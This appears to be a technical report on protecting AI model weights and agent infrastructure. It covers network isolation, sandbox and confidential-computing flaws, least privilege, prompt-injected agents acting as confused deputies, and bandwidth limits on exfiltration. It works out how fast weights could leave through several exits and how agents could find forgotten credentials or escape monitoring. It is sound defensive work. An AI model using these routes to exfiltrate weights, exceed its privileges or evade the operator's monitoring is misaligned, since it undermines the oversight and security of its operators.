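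An air-gapped network is physically disconnected from the internet and from the organisation's other networks. To get in, an intruder has to recruit or deceive someone inside, tamper with equipment before delivery, or hide an attack in a file that staff carry in. States have breached such networks. For example, the Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is widely believed to have reached them on removable drives.

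In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose such a network for the most valuable models. Model development, training and internal use all take place inside it. Its "weight enclaves" hold the machines that need direct access to the weights and run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. The network can span several buildings if encrypted links join them, but each enclave must stay in one building. Staff may not bring wireless devices, cameras or microphones into the protected areas.

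Under this isolation, large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media, so training one model across several sites may be infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that updates could be carried between sites once a day. The industry is moving in the opposite direction. Guo and Tomlinson describe companies joining distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train together almost in real time, because a single site can't supply enough power and cooling.

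Training data still has to be brought into an air-gapped network. The SL5 draft requires staff to hold the data in a staging area and screen it for hostile content, but says that reliable screening against sophisticated attackers is an unsolved research problem. Air gaps are also unsuitable for public model-hosting platforms.

### Dividing the network

Most AI infrastructure needs to stay connected, so segmentation limits which parts can communicate. The operator lists the connections each service needs, groups machines with similar needs and risks, and blocks all other connections between the groups. On a hosting platform, the machines that process uploads might form one segment, the public website another, and the storage for private models a third. A firewall, or a rule in each server's network software, enforces the division.

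In the NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues build on, separation is a matter of degree. An organisation can separate two parts of a system logically, with rules on shared equipment, or physically, by placing them in different racks, rooms or cities. Logical segments are cheap and easy to change, which is also their weakness, since one mistaken rule can join two of them. Kubernetes, which many AI data centres use to manage containers, lets all containers communicate until the operator adds restrictions.

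Segmentation blocks connections that the operator hasn't allowed, but it does much less to stop an intruder from misusing the allowed ones. If the upload machines may query a database, an intruder on one of them can send hostile queries to it. If the database software has a flaw that those queries can exploit, the intruder can enter the database's segment as well.

### The management plane

Schedulers, identity services and firmware controllers need connections to nearly every segment. An intruder who controls the scheduler can use its normal functions to start programs on other machines, without breaking out of a container or guessing a password. One who controls the identity service can issue valid credentials, and one who controls the hypervisors' administration tools can copy a running virtual machine, including its memory. These attacks can succeed even when all the boundaries between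 workloads are intact.

The usual defence is to give the management plane its own network, with its own switches where possible, and to allow access only from a few hardened computers that administrators use for nothing else. Ordinary workloads should have no route to it. The firmware controllers are harder to isolate because they sit on the same motherboards as the workloads. Guo and Tomlinson list several known weaknesses in them, including flaws that allow full remote access and ways to move from the controller to the server it manages. An operator who rents out whole servers must also prevent customers from moving from the server into the management network.

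Complete separation is impossible because a scheduler has to reach the servers it manages. An operator can reduce the damage from a compromise by running separate schedulers and identity services for its most sensitive cluster, so that an attacker who takes over the research cluster's management plane doesn't also gain control of the machines that hold finished weights. Many operators resist this because one system is cheaper to run than two and gives engineers a single place to look when something breaks.

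### Accelerators and the links between them

Accelerators in the same rack exchange data over very fast direct links, and specialised networks connect the racks. Many of these networks use remote direct memory access, which allows one machine to read or write another's memory without involving the other's operating system. This saves time at every step of training, but it also bypasses the operating system, where a conventional security program would examine the traffic. That is the main reason for the lack of inspection points that the Foundation for American Innovation identified.

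An operator can draw the isolation boundary around the whole group of accelerators working on a job and treat the group as a single machine. This keeps other jobs out if the network hardware enforces the boundary. But if an intruder compromises one server in a training job that uses ten thousand accelerators, the boundary offers little protection to the job's other servers.

Thiergart and colleagues would also require accelerators to encrypt everything they send to one another. Encryption protects against cable tapping but not against a compromised accelerator that legitimately belongs to the job, because that accelerator has the keys. It also makes traffic between the chips even harder to inspect.

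Operators that serve models to customers often divide one accelerator among several tenants to keep it busy. If the system doesn't clear the accelerator's memory after a task, the next tenant may be able to read data left behind by the last one, such as parts of a prompt. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which an attack on a graphics processor's memory altered the models stored there and made them much less accurate. Clearing memory between tasks removes the leftover data and takes little time. Giving each tenant a whole accelerator is safer, but the operator loses much of the income that sharing was meant to bring in.

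### Uploaded models and leaks between customers

Some common model file formats store Python objects along with instructions for rebuilding them, and a program that loads such a file carries out those instructions. Hugging Face promotes safetensors, a format that holds only the numbers and a description of their layout. This solves the problem for weights, but many models and some datasets also come with custom code. Guo and Tomlinson report that incidents involving malicious models on platforms such as Hugging Face have risen significantly. A platform should therefore treat a stranger's model as a stranger's program and load it in a sandbox.

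A sandbox can still leak. Vercel, a cloud company, sells a sandbox service for code written by AI agents and runs each customer's code in its own Firecracker microVM. During Vercel's 2026 security challenge, the researcher Paulos Yibelo found that code inside one of these microVMs could read the host's memory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Vercel confirmed the leak on its live service. Yibelo also took full control of a host, but only on test machines. According to Vercel, no one in the challenge showed they could read a customer's files or secrets, and no one has reported a real attack.

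The flaw was in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel, which handles traffic for every guest; the microVM itself had not failed. Yibelo's company found no misconfiguration on Vercel's part. A kernel patch adds a missing check in five places, but its author calls it a partial measure, so further work on the same code is likely.

A similar case occurred a month later at DigitalOcean, a general cloud provider whose customers also share hosts. Researchers from the security firm Terra Security used a rented virtual machine to read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory, which on a shared server can include the memory of other customers' machines. The cause was an error in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. It affected only hosts with AMD processors that allowed guests to run their own virtual machines, a feature called nested virtualization. DigitalOcean patched its hosts without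 any action from customers, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). Other operators could update the kernel or turn off nested virtualization. Many of the cloud providers the researchers surveyed were never vulnerable because they had not enabled it.

That last detail is encouraging, since removing unneeded features is an old precaution that takes little effort. But the error, introduced by a security fix in 2022, went unnoticed for almost four years. The Linux kernel's own team scored its severity at 8.8 out of 10, while the software company Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.6. An operator that schedules its patches by severity could have acted at once or waited weeks, depending on which score it used. There is no evidence that criminals exploited the flaw, but nobody has published a way to detect past attempts.

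In both cases the attacker first needed to run code inside a guest. Getting that access is a real obstacle on a corporate network, but anyone with an account already has it on a platform that sells guests to the public.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects a guest from a hostile host, unlike the boundaries described so far, which protect the host and its other guests from a hostile guest. The processor encrypts the guest's memory and blocks the hypervisor from accessing it, so even the operator's administrators shouldn't be able to read it.

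A model's owner could use a protected virtual machine to run the model's weights in someone else's data centre. The owner sends the weights encrypted. When the virtual machine starts, the processor measures its software and signs a report of the result, a step called attestation. The owner checks that the report comes from a genuine chip and describes the expected software, and only then releases the decryption key.

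The protection depends on the chip and its firmware being sound. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two laboratory attacks on AMD's version, SEV-SNP. Both let a malicious host read data from a protected machine. Mior could also alter the machine's memory and make a malicious guest produce an attestation report describing a harmless one, which defeats the check the owner relies on. Each attack needs control of the hypervisor, and Mior also needs control of the firmware that starts the server. These conditions are demanding for an outsider but easy to meet for a hostile operator, whom SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out.

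AMD has issued fixes, and it planned to deliver the final pieces to server makers in November and December 2026. Someone who rents a protected machine still depends on the operator to install them.

Accelerators complicate isolation further because the weights must leave the main processor to be used. Thiergart and colleagues find that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depends on the protected environment of the server's main processor, so a flaw there could undermine the accelerator too. Commercial vendors also exclude physical attacks on the chip from the protection they promise.

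Even flawless confidential computing would not prevent bugs in the program it protects, or stop that program from sending the weights to an outsider over a permitted connection. Nor would it protect anyone from the program. If the program is an AI agent that has gone beyond its task, the encryption also hides the agent's memory from the operator's monitoring tools. An operator worried mainly about its own models may therefore prefer an ordinary virtual machine, which it can inspect.

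### Two sandboxes and one package store

Suppose a laboratory runs two agents, A and B, in separate microVMs. The firewall blocks all traffic between them and to the internet. Both may connect only to one internal store of software packages. Are A and B isolated from each other?

One way to answer is to draw every program, machine and service as a point, with an arrow from one point to another if the first can send something that the second will store or act on. One point can influence another if a chain of arrows connects the first to the second. No arrow directly connects sandboxes A and B, but A sends requests to the package store and the store sends packages to B, so A can influence B through the store. Whether anything harmful can travel along this path depends on the store.

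Two sandboxes that share a package store are not isolated from each other if the store accepts uploads from them. The agent in sandbox A can leave a package there and the agent in sandbox B can install it, without either agent breaking a rule or exploiting a flaw. A store that fetches missing packages from the internet on request also gives both sandboxes an indirect path out, and a package fetched for one agent may later reach the other.

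If instead the store is a fixed collection that no request can change, A has no permitted way to pass a package to B, and the two are isolated as long as the store's software works correctly. If A finds a flaw in that software and takes control of the store, it can send B altered packages, which B will run. The boundary between A and B is therefore only as strong as the store, however good the microVMs are. Vercel makes the same point about its own service, saying that an agent doesn't have to break out of a virtual machine if Vercel or any other operator has overlooked a single network path.

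If *n* sandboxes all use one store, there are *n*(*n* − 1) such paths from one sandbox to another, so ten sandboxes with no direct links have 90. Other shared services, such as a logging system or an identity service, add more. The management plane has arrows to everything, so workloads under the same management plane are isolated from each other only if that plane is secure.

Isolation depends on the whole graph of permitted connections, so an operator can't establish it by testing one sandbox at a time. A better check starts from a sandbox that runs untrusted code and assumes that an intruder can take over every service the sandbox can reach, then every service those can reach, and so on. If the intruder could get to model weights or another customer's data this way, the operator has to remove a connection or split a service. The assumption is pessimistic, since most services won't be compromised,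 but it shows which services the operator is relying on. A shared package service mattered in OpenAI's test of July 2026.

For A and B, the laboratory could give each sandbox its own read-only copy of the packages and fill both copies from a system that accepts no connections from either. This takes some extra storage, and the agents have to wait when they need a package that nobody has approved. The laboratory would also have to repeat the check whenever the graph changes. If an engineer later gives a shared store access to the checkpoint folder, a single flaw could let every sandbox that uses the store reach the weights, even though no sandbox's settings have changed.

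## Least privilege for people, programs and agents

Even after an operator removes every unnecessary connection, training jobs still need access to their data and engineers to the servers. Least privilege is meant to limit the permissions that come with those connections, and therefore what an intruder could do over them.

### The principle and its reasons

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They had in mind computers that many people share. In their airline example, a reservation agent can cancel a booking for a passenger they can name, but the airline may not want that agent to print the whole passenger list. They argued that least privilege would mainly limit the damage from an accident or error. It would also leave investigators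 fewer programs to examine after somebody misused a privilege.

Some of the paper's seven companion principles help explain why least privilege is hard to maintain. One is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a rule usually blocks a legitimate request, which the user soon reports, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets somebody in and may go unnoticed. Permissions accumulate for much the same reason, because a researcher who lacks one complains within minutes but nobody complains about having one they don't use.

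Another companion principle, "least common mechanism", is that designers should share as little machinery between users as possible, because anything shared may carry information from one to another. A package store shared by two otherwise separate sandboxes is a modern example of this risk.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Someone still has to judge which privileges a job needs, which is most of the practical difficulty.

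### Identities, roles and credentials

A system can limit permissions only if it can tell its users apart. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "principal" for whatever receives permissions and is accountable for using them. A principal may be a person, a program or an agent. If three programs use one account, the system can't give them different permissions, and its logs don't show which of them deleted a file.

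Administrators usually attach permissions to a role, such as "data engineer", and assign people to it instead of granting permissions to each person. Roles are easy to manage, but each one has to cover the member who needs the most access, so everyone else in it gets more access than they need.

The simplest credential for a program is a fixed key that an engineer pastes into a configuration file. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about the security of AI agents, notes that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that anyone who finds one can use it. It is safer for an identity service to issue each job a separate credential when the job starts. This credential opens only the files the job needs and expires soon afterwards.

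Expiry also eases a problem that Saltzer and Schroeder described: how to withdraw access from someone who is using it. Cutting them off at once may ruin their work, and letting them finish may expose something sensitive. If credentials are short-lived, the operator can stop renewing them and know when access will end. Operators still need a way to cancel a credential immediately in an emergency.

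Organisations also have to control who can change permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a file. Checking the file's list of readers is not enough, because O'Hara may be able to edit that list or change who may edit it. Many organisations now keep such lists in the code repositories their coding agents work on. An agent with no access to model weights could gain it by changing one line, unless a person has to approve the change.

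### A second person and a time limit

For the most sensitive actions, such as exporting model weights, an operator can require two people to agree. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to Roger Needham, who pointed out its relevance to computers in 1973. They compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box.

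Two-person approval depends on the second person checking the request. NIST warns that agents which constantly ask for permission train people to click "allow" without reading. Criminals exploit the same habit by flooding employees with login prompts until one of them approves. Two-person approval therefore works best for rare actions.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, suggests that several agents could approve actions of moderate importance, with a person also approving the most important ones. This would save staff time, but if the approving agents run the same model as the requesting agent, a document that deceives one may deceive them all, and their separate approvals would then effectively be a single check.

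Administrators need powerful rights, but seldom all the time. Under just-in-time access, an engineer requests administrator rights for a stated purpose, a colleague or an automatic rule approves the request, and the system removes the rights after a set period. An engineer who needs these rights for two hours a week then holds them for only about 1 per cent of the week. Someone who steals the engineer's laptop during the other 166 hours gets only ordinary access, unless they can also get an approval. Operators usually keep an emergency account in case the approval system fails, and that account needs close monitoring. NIST reports that just-in-time access is still far from universal.

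### Zero trust

Many network operators once trusted any connection from inside the building, so an intruder who got past the outer firewall could move around with little resistance. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020, NIST SP 800-207) describes an alternative in which the operator assumes that an attacker is already on the network. Every request for a resource needs authorisation, wherever it comes from, and the requester gets only the access that the task needs.

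They compare the older arrangement to an airport. Passengers go through a security check, and then everyone in the departure area is trusted equally. Zero trust moves the checks closer to each gate, which shrinks the area where people can move unchecked.

Suppose an evaluation job requests a checkpoint from the storage system. An enforcement point in front of the storage intercepts the request and passes it to a policy engine. The engine checks the job's identity, the state of the machine it runs on, the sensitivity of the checkpoint and perhaps whether the request fits the job's usual behaviour. If the engine approves the request, a third component, the policy administrator, opens a session between the job and that checkpoint. A request for a different checkpoint needs a new decision, and running inside the data centre does not count in the job's favour.

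It is less clear how often the system must check. Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of decisions about each request, but one of their seven tenets grants access per session, and they accept that the check may have happened "sometime recently". Saltzer and Schroeder had already advised scepticism towards systems that save time by remembering earlier decisions, because permissions may have changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that receives its permissions at start-up and keeps relying on them. An attacker who compromises one of the agent's tools can therefore use account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time.

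Checking every action is impossible in some parts of an AI data centre. Requiring a policy decision before each memory transfer between accelerators would halt a training job, so the operator has to authorise the whole job when it starts. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation may not be able to follow all seven tenets of zero trust in full, and expect most organisations to combine zero trust with conventional perimeter defences.

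Zero trust makes access to the network less useful to an intruder. It does much less to stop an intruder who uses a valid credential for things it permits. It also makes the policy engine an attractive target, since whoever controls it can approve their own requests.

### A hundred jobs and one credential

Suppose a laboratory runs a hundred data-processing jobs around the clock, and each job needs to read one of the hundred folders in a shared store. To save time, an engineer gave all the jobs the same credential, which can read and write the entire store and never expires. An intruder takes over one job and copies its credential.

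In the alternative arrangement, each job has its own credential, which can only read that job's folder and expires after an hour. The jobs pass their results to a collection service, which writes them to a different store.

| | One shared credential | A hundred separate credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Folders the intruder can read | 100 | 1 |
| Folders the intruder can alter | 100 | 0 |
| How long a stolen copy works | Until somebody replaces it | At most one hour |
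| Jobs that lose access if the operator cancels the credential | 100 | 1 |
| Permission rules to maintain | 1 | 100 |
| Credentials to issue per day | 0 | 2,400 |

The right to alter files may be the most dangerous part of the shared credential. The other 99 jobs will load whatever the intruder leaves in their folders, so a malicious file can compromise them without the intruder breaking into another machine. The shared credential also slows the response, because the store's logs show the same name for every job, and staff have a reason to hesitate before cancelling a credential when that stops all the work.

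If each job independently has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that an intruder gets into at least one of the hundred is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With the shared credential, any such intrusion exposes the entire store, so the expected exposure is about 63 folders a year, compared with one folder a year with separate credentials.

This calculation assumes that the jobs fail independently. If they all run the same flawed software, an intruder who can break into one can probably break into the rest and collect all hundred credentials. The intruder could then read everything under either arrangement, although the separate credentials would still prevent changes to the store. A hundred agents running the same model may share weaknesses in the same way.

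Expiry helps less than the other two changes. An intruder who stays inside the job receives each new credential as the job renews it, so the one-hour limit applies only to copies taken elsewhere. At one gigabyte per second, an hour is also long enough to copy 3.6 terabytes, which is more than the 2 terabytes needed to store a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each. Short lifetimes are most useful against credentials found weeks later in an old log.

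The second arrangement takes very little computing, since issuing 2,400 credentials a day means one every 36 seconds. Reliability is a bigger problem. If the issuing service breaks down, jobs begin to lose access as their credentials expire, and within an hour all hundred have lost it. Renewing every half hour doubles the number of credentials but lets every job survive a half-hour outage. The laboratory also has to write a hundred rules, which takes about 17 hours at ten minutes each, and revise them as the jobs change. Because the issuing service can create a credential for any folder, the laboratory has to protect the service as part of the management plane.

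Most laboratories that run a hundred jobs should be willing to accept this burden. A laboratory that isn't can still make the shared credential read-only if it moves the results to a separate store. This requires changing one rule and reduces the number of folders an intruder can alter from a hundred to zero.

### What is hard in an AI laboratory

It is difficult to predict what access a research task will need. Someone trying to find out why a model behaves strangely may want to compare twenty checkpoints, the data behind each and a colleague's abandoned experiment, and may not know which of them matters until afterwards. If every request takes a day to approve, the work slows down, and managers soon grant the whole team access to everything. Most researchers need to use the most valuable weights but few need to copy them, so a more workable compromise is to keep those weights behind a service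 that runs experiments on them and returns the results, while giving researchers broad access to code and small models.

Automated jobs usually outnumber the staff. If 500 researchers each start twenty jobs a day, the laboratory needs 10,000 credentials daily. Reviewing each for one minute would take 167 hours, so software has to derive the permissions from a description of the job. This works well if the software checks the description against the submitter's rights. Otherwise, anyone who can write a description can choose their own permissions.

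Least privilege is even harder to apply to agents because nobody can fully list their needs in advance. An agent that has to fix a failing training run might need only a log file, or it might need the data loader, the scheduler's settings and permission to restart the job. One option is to start the agent with very little access and let it ask for more, but this brings back the problem of people approving requests without reading them. NIST mentions another option, in which a person approves a "flight plan" of the agent's intended actions before it starts. This reduces interruptions, but the agent will need a new plan if it runs into an obstacle.

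An agent's actual access can also exceed what the operator granted. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may find orphaned credentials, keys that no one manages any more, and use them to gain further privileges. An agent that can read a file containing an administrator's key effectively has the administrator's rights, whatever its own permissions. An operator therefore has to check the agent's own account and search for keys within its reach. One of the incidents of 2026 involved a shared credential in OpenAI's research environment.

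Combining permissions can create a further risk that permissions on individual files don't prevent. An agent might have legitimate access to code, meeting notes and experiment results, none of which reveals an important training method on its own. It could reconstruct the method by reading all three, then give it to a user who had access to only one of them.

### The confused deputy

A program can also cause harm without exceeding its permissions, if someone gets it to use them for the wrong purpose. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computing time in the 1970s. The company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics about its own use, so engineers gave it permission to write files in its home directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

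The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging information. One user entered the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

Neither the compiler's code nor the operating system's check had malfunctioned. According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Checking for forbidden file names would have been a poor remedy, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. When Hardy last wrote down the system's conditions for opening a file, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Adding exceptions risked creating security holes, and every new restriction broke a program that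 somebody used.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and conventional access control are fundamentally different.

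AI agents are unusually easy to confuse in this way. The compiler received the file name separately from its instructions, whereas a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any document it reads as one stream of text. It may follow a command from any of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad rights to write files. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The logs of such actions are misleading because they show a trusted agent acting within its permissions.

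Narrower permissions would have prevented this, since installing patches doesn't require deleting firewall logs. Delegation would also have prevented it. Under delegation, the agent acts with the rights of the person who made the request, and this employee had no right to delete the logs.

But delegation does not protect users from hostile documents. If an agent reads Alice's email and a stranger's message tells it to forward her files, it can do so using Alice's own rights. If a task requires both reading untrusted text and sending messages, the operator can't make it safe by removing one of those rights. The operator can divide the work, so that one agent reads strangers' text but has no power to act, and another carries out actions. The guidance recommends separating these "Reader" and "Actuator" roles. The two agents must exchange only very limited information, such as a choice from a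 fixed list, or the hostile instruction may be passed on as well.

### Agent identity and authorisation

In February 2026, NIST asked for advice on these problems in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Among other things, NIST asked how an organisation could establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", how an agent could prove that it was acting on someone's behalf, and whether its permissions should change when it gained new tools.

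Several of the standards under consideration are already used to manage ordinary software. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to a service without revealing a password. SPIFFE gives each running program its own cryptographic identity, and SCIM can create and remove accounts across many systems. NIST's later post describes newer additions that suit agents. One requires the holder of a token to prove that it also has a secret key, so a copy of the token alone is useless. Another is intended to carry authorisation along a chain of people and agents so that each agent passes on no more authority than it received.

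The proposal covers agents that an organisation runs on its own systems for office work, security or software development, and excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. This is a reasonable starting point because an organisation can issue identities to its own agents, but an attacker's agents won't register for them. Agent identity can help stop an attacker's agents only indirectly, by making stolen credentials harder to use.

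Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses. By November, the NCCoE had published a summary of the comments and opened an online collection of resources, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It was still inviting comments and had not settled on a demonstration.

The guidance from the six agencies, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is more specific. It advises organisations to:

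- give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and keep a registry of approved agents
- refuse access to any agent or key that is not in the registry, and regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running
- forbid agents to change their own privileges, and attach an expiry time and a record to every delegation
- keep agents from writing to the logs that record their actions

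The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Few AI laboratories are likely to follow this advice, because they want agents to work on training code and experiments, which are among their most sensitive assets. The agencies' other recommendations therefore matter more for these laboratories.

### Evidence that it works

The case for least privilege rests mostly on reasoning and experience. Saltzer and Schroeder drew their principles from work on real systems but did not measure how many intrusions those principles prevented. The six agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios and report no results from organisations that followed it. NIST's post on agents draws on public comments and conversations with industry, which are good evidence of common mistakes but don't show how much harm the remedies prevent.

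There is better evidence that organisations can build such systems. For NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), the NCCoE and its partners used commercial products to build working zero trust systems that assess the user's role, the device's health and the resource's sensitivity at the time of access. This shows that zero trust is more than a slogan, but it doesn't establish how a determined attacker would respond, which Rose and colleagues listed as a knowledge gap in 2020.

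Still, the missing measurements matter less here than they would for a new kind of alarm. If a credential can't open a folder and the storage software works correctly, no attacker, however capable, can use it to read the folder. It remains uncertain how often organisations achieve such narrow permissions, and how often attackers get around them through software flaws, forgotten keys or confused deputies.

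A laboratory can measure some of this on its own systems by listing everything a job's credential opens and comparing the list with what the job used over the past month. In the shared-credential example, the credential opens a hundred folders and the job uses one. For an agent, the laboratory also has to count every key the agent could find and everything those keys open.

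## Egress control and the limits of outbound filtering

Narrow permissions reduce what an intruder can read, but an intruder who still reads something valuable has to send it somewhere. Egress control gives the operator a chance to prevent that. Methods range from refusing connections to slowing them down, and they differ in how much they reveal about the traffic.

### Refusing connections

To contact an outside server, a program usually looks up the server's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical address. It then opens a connection to that address and, in most cases, encrypts what it sends. A firewall at the edge of the network can check the address, the type of connection and the amount of data, but not the encrypted content.

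Many networks allow every outbound connection except those to addresses known to be malicious. Deny by default, which NIST's SC-7(5) calls for, blocks any connection that nobody has approved. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has set its computing clusters to deny outbound connections by default, as part of a security drive that began in early April. The change also makes exceptions easier to review, because somebody has to request each one.

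An outbound deny rule normally blocks only connections that start inside the network. Servers can still reply to outside requests, as they must to be useful. A cluster that serves models to customers therefore always has an outbound channel, and an intruder who controls one of its servers can try to put stolen data in the replies.

The approved exceptions form an allowlist. Listing IP addresses works poorly for cloud services, because large providers serve many customers from the same addresses and change them often. Listing domain names is better, but a name usually identifies the provider rather than the account. If a laboratory approves a storage service because it keeps its own checkpoints there, the allowlist would also let an intruder copy them to another account on that service. The operator needs a further rule that distinguishes between accounts. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report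 lists a restriction of this kind, which stops anyone writing model weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter.

DNS lookups need their own rule because the name in a query can contain information, and the query may travel to whoever runs that domain. An operator that blocks all connections but permits any lookup therefore leaves a narrow channel for sending data out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend protective DNS, a filtering service that refuses lookups for known attack sites, but it doesn't stop lookups for a domain that an attacker has just registered. For a sandbox with a short allowlist, the operator can answer lookups only for the names on the list.

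### Proxies and content inspection

A proxy is a server that makes connections on a program's behalf. The program has no direct route to the internet, so it sends its request to the proxy, which checks the request, fetches the material and passes it back. The proxy can check details that a firewall can't, such as the exact page and whether the program is downloading or uploading. To check encrypted traffic this way, it has to decrypt each message and encrypt it again. Passwords and customer data then pass through one server in readable form, which makes the proxy a valuable target.

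Every request to download a page also sends some information to the server. A rule that permits downloads and forbids uploads blocks the obvious way to send a file but leaves this smaller channel open.

A proxy can also keep credentials away from the programs that use them. Anthropic recommends that outside testers of its models' hacking ability give a sandbox only one outside connection by default, to the model's API, and keep the API keys outside the sandbox. A proxy can add the key to a request after it leaves the sandbox. An agent that has never held the key can't leak it, although it can still send requests through the proxy.

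Data-loss prevention software compares the content of outbound material with patterns such as the typical format of a key, or with fingerprints of known files, and blocks matches. This works well against an employee who attaches the wrong document to an email, but poorly against an intruder who encrypts the document first, because the encrypted version matches nothing. The operator can block everything the software can't read, but that would also block many legitimate encrypted files.

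File tainting is a stronger method, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve for defence against leading state agencies. The operating system marks a sensitive file, adds the same mark to every copy or export, and refuses to write marked data to unapproved destinations. Because the mark depends on where the data came from, changing the content should not remove it. But a person can read the document on one machine and type a summary on another.

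An operator can also use software that records how much data each machine normally sends and raises an alert when the total is unusual. This works on encrypted traffic, but an intruder can avoid it by sending a little each day. Unusual traffic is also hard to define in AI data centres, where copying terabytes of training data or checkpoints is routine. And an alert doesn't stop the transfer. Over a link of 10 gigabits a second, a terabyte leaves in 13 minutes, possibly before anyone has read the alert.

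### The arithmetic of a bandwidth limit

A hard limit on bandwidth makes the transfer take longer, whatever the content and wherever it goes. The calculation is

time = size / rate,

with the size in bits and the rate in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 10 megabits a second it takes 800,000 seconds to send, or 9.3 days. The table gives the times for several secrets, ignoring the short delay in setting up a connection.

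| Secret | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| The same weights at a quarter of the precision | 250 gigabytes | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| Weights of a small model | 10 gigabytes | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| A compressed code repository | 100 megabytes | 0.08 seconds | 80 seconds | 13 minutes |
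| A page describing a research method | 5 kilobytes | 0.004 milliseconds | 4 milliseconds | 40 milliseconds |
| A credential | 100 bytes | under 0.001 milliseconds | 0.08 milliseconds | 0.8 milliseconds |

Rate limits protect large secrets and not small ones. No usable network is slow enough to hold back a credential.

Even for large secrets, the limit only delays a theft, and the security team still has to notice and stop it. At 10 megabits a second, an intruder takes 108 gigabytes in a day, about a ninth of the terabyte, and has all of it on the tenth day if the team never notices. An operator can also set the limit according to how long its team needs. To make a terabyte take at least 30 days, it has to hold total outbound traffic to about 3 megabits a second.

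Reducing the amount of data to send reduces the time. Ordinary compression helps a thief only modestly, because trained weights contain little repetition. Storing each weight with fewer bits helps much more, though the model loses some quality. Cutting 16 bits to 4 makes the file four times smaller. Guo and Tomlinson describe accelerators already shifting from 32-bit and 64-bit numbers to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit ones, which save memory and power. Smaller models shrink the file further. If a company has made modest changes to a model whose weights are public, a thief needs only the differences.

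A limit on outbound traffic has to apply to the total across every exit, including those that staff use for backups or for copying data to another site, because an intruder may be able to use many exits at once. A terabyte of model weights takes 9.3 days to leave through one gateway limited to 10 megabits a second, but only 22 hours through ten such gateways. If the weights are also reduced to a quarter of their precision, the transfer takes less than six hours. If the operator limits each of a thousand servers to 1 megabit a second but sets no overall limit, an intruder who controls them all can send out the full terabyte in just over two hours.

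A limit on outbound data rate has to leave room for legitimate traffic. A service that sends 10 million text replies a day, at 4 kilobytes each, averages 3.7 megabits a second, so a tight limit is practical. A service a hundred times as busy averages 370 megabits a second, and at that rate a terabyte takes six hours to send. The limit therefore gives less protection as a service grows, unless the operator also holds each server to its own normal rate and an intruder controls only a few servers.

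If incoming traffic were limited to 10 megabits a second, 100 terabytes of training data would take more than two and a half years to arrive. Guo and Tomlinson suggest capping traffic in both directions at some high-security centres, but they give no rates. An operator can set a much higher limit for incoming traffic than for outgoing, but the outgoing limit still restricts how fast data can come in, because the receiving machine normally has to send acknowledgements.

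Whoever administers the gateway can usually raise the bandwidth limit, so this control too depends on the management plane. For this reason, the proposed SL5 standard would limit bandwidth physically. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic was using such limits by May 2025, when its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* listed them among more than 100 new security controls. The company introduced these protections, known as ASL-3, with its model Claude Opus 4 to stop most attackers without state backing from stealing model weights. It presented many of the other controls as established good practice but called the limits "experimental" and their first version "preliminary".

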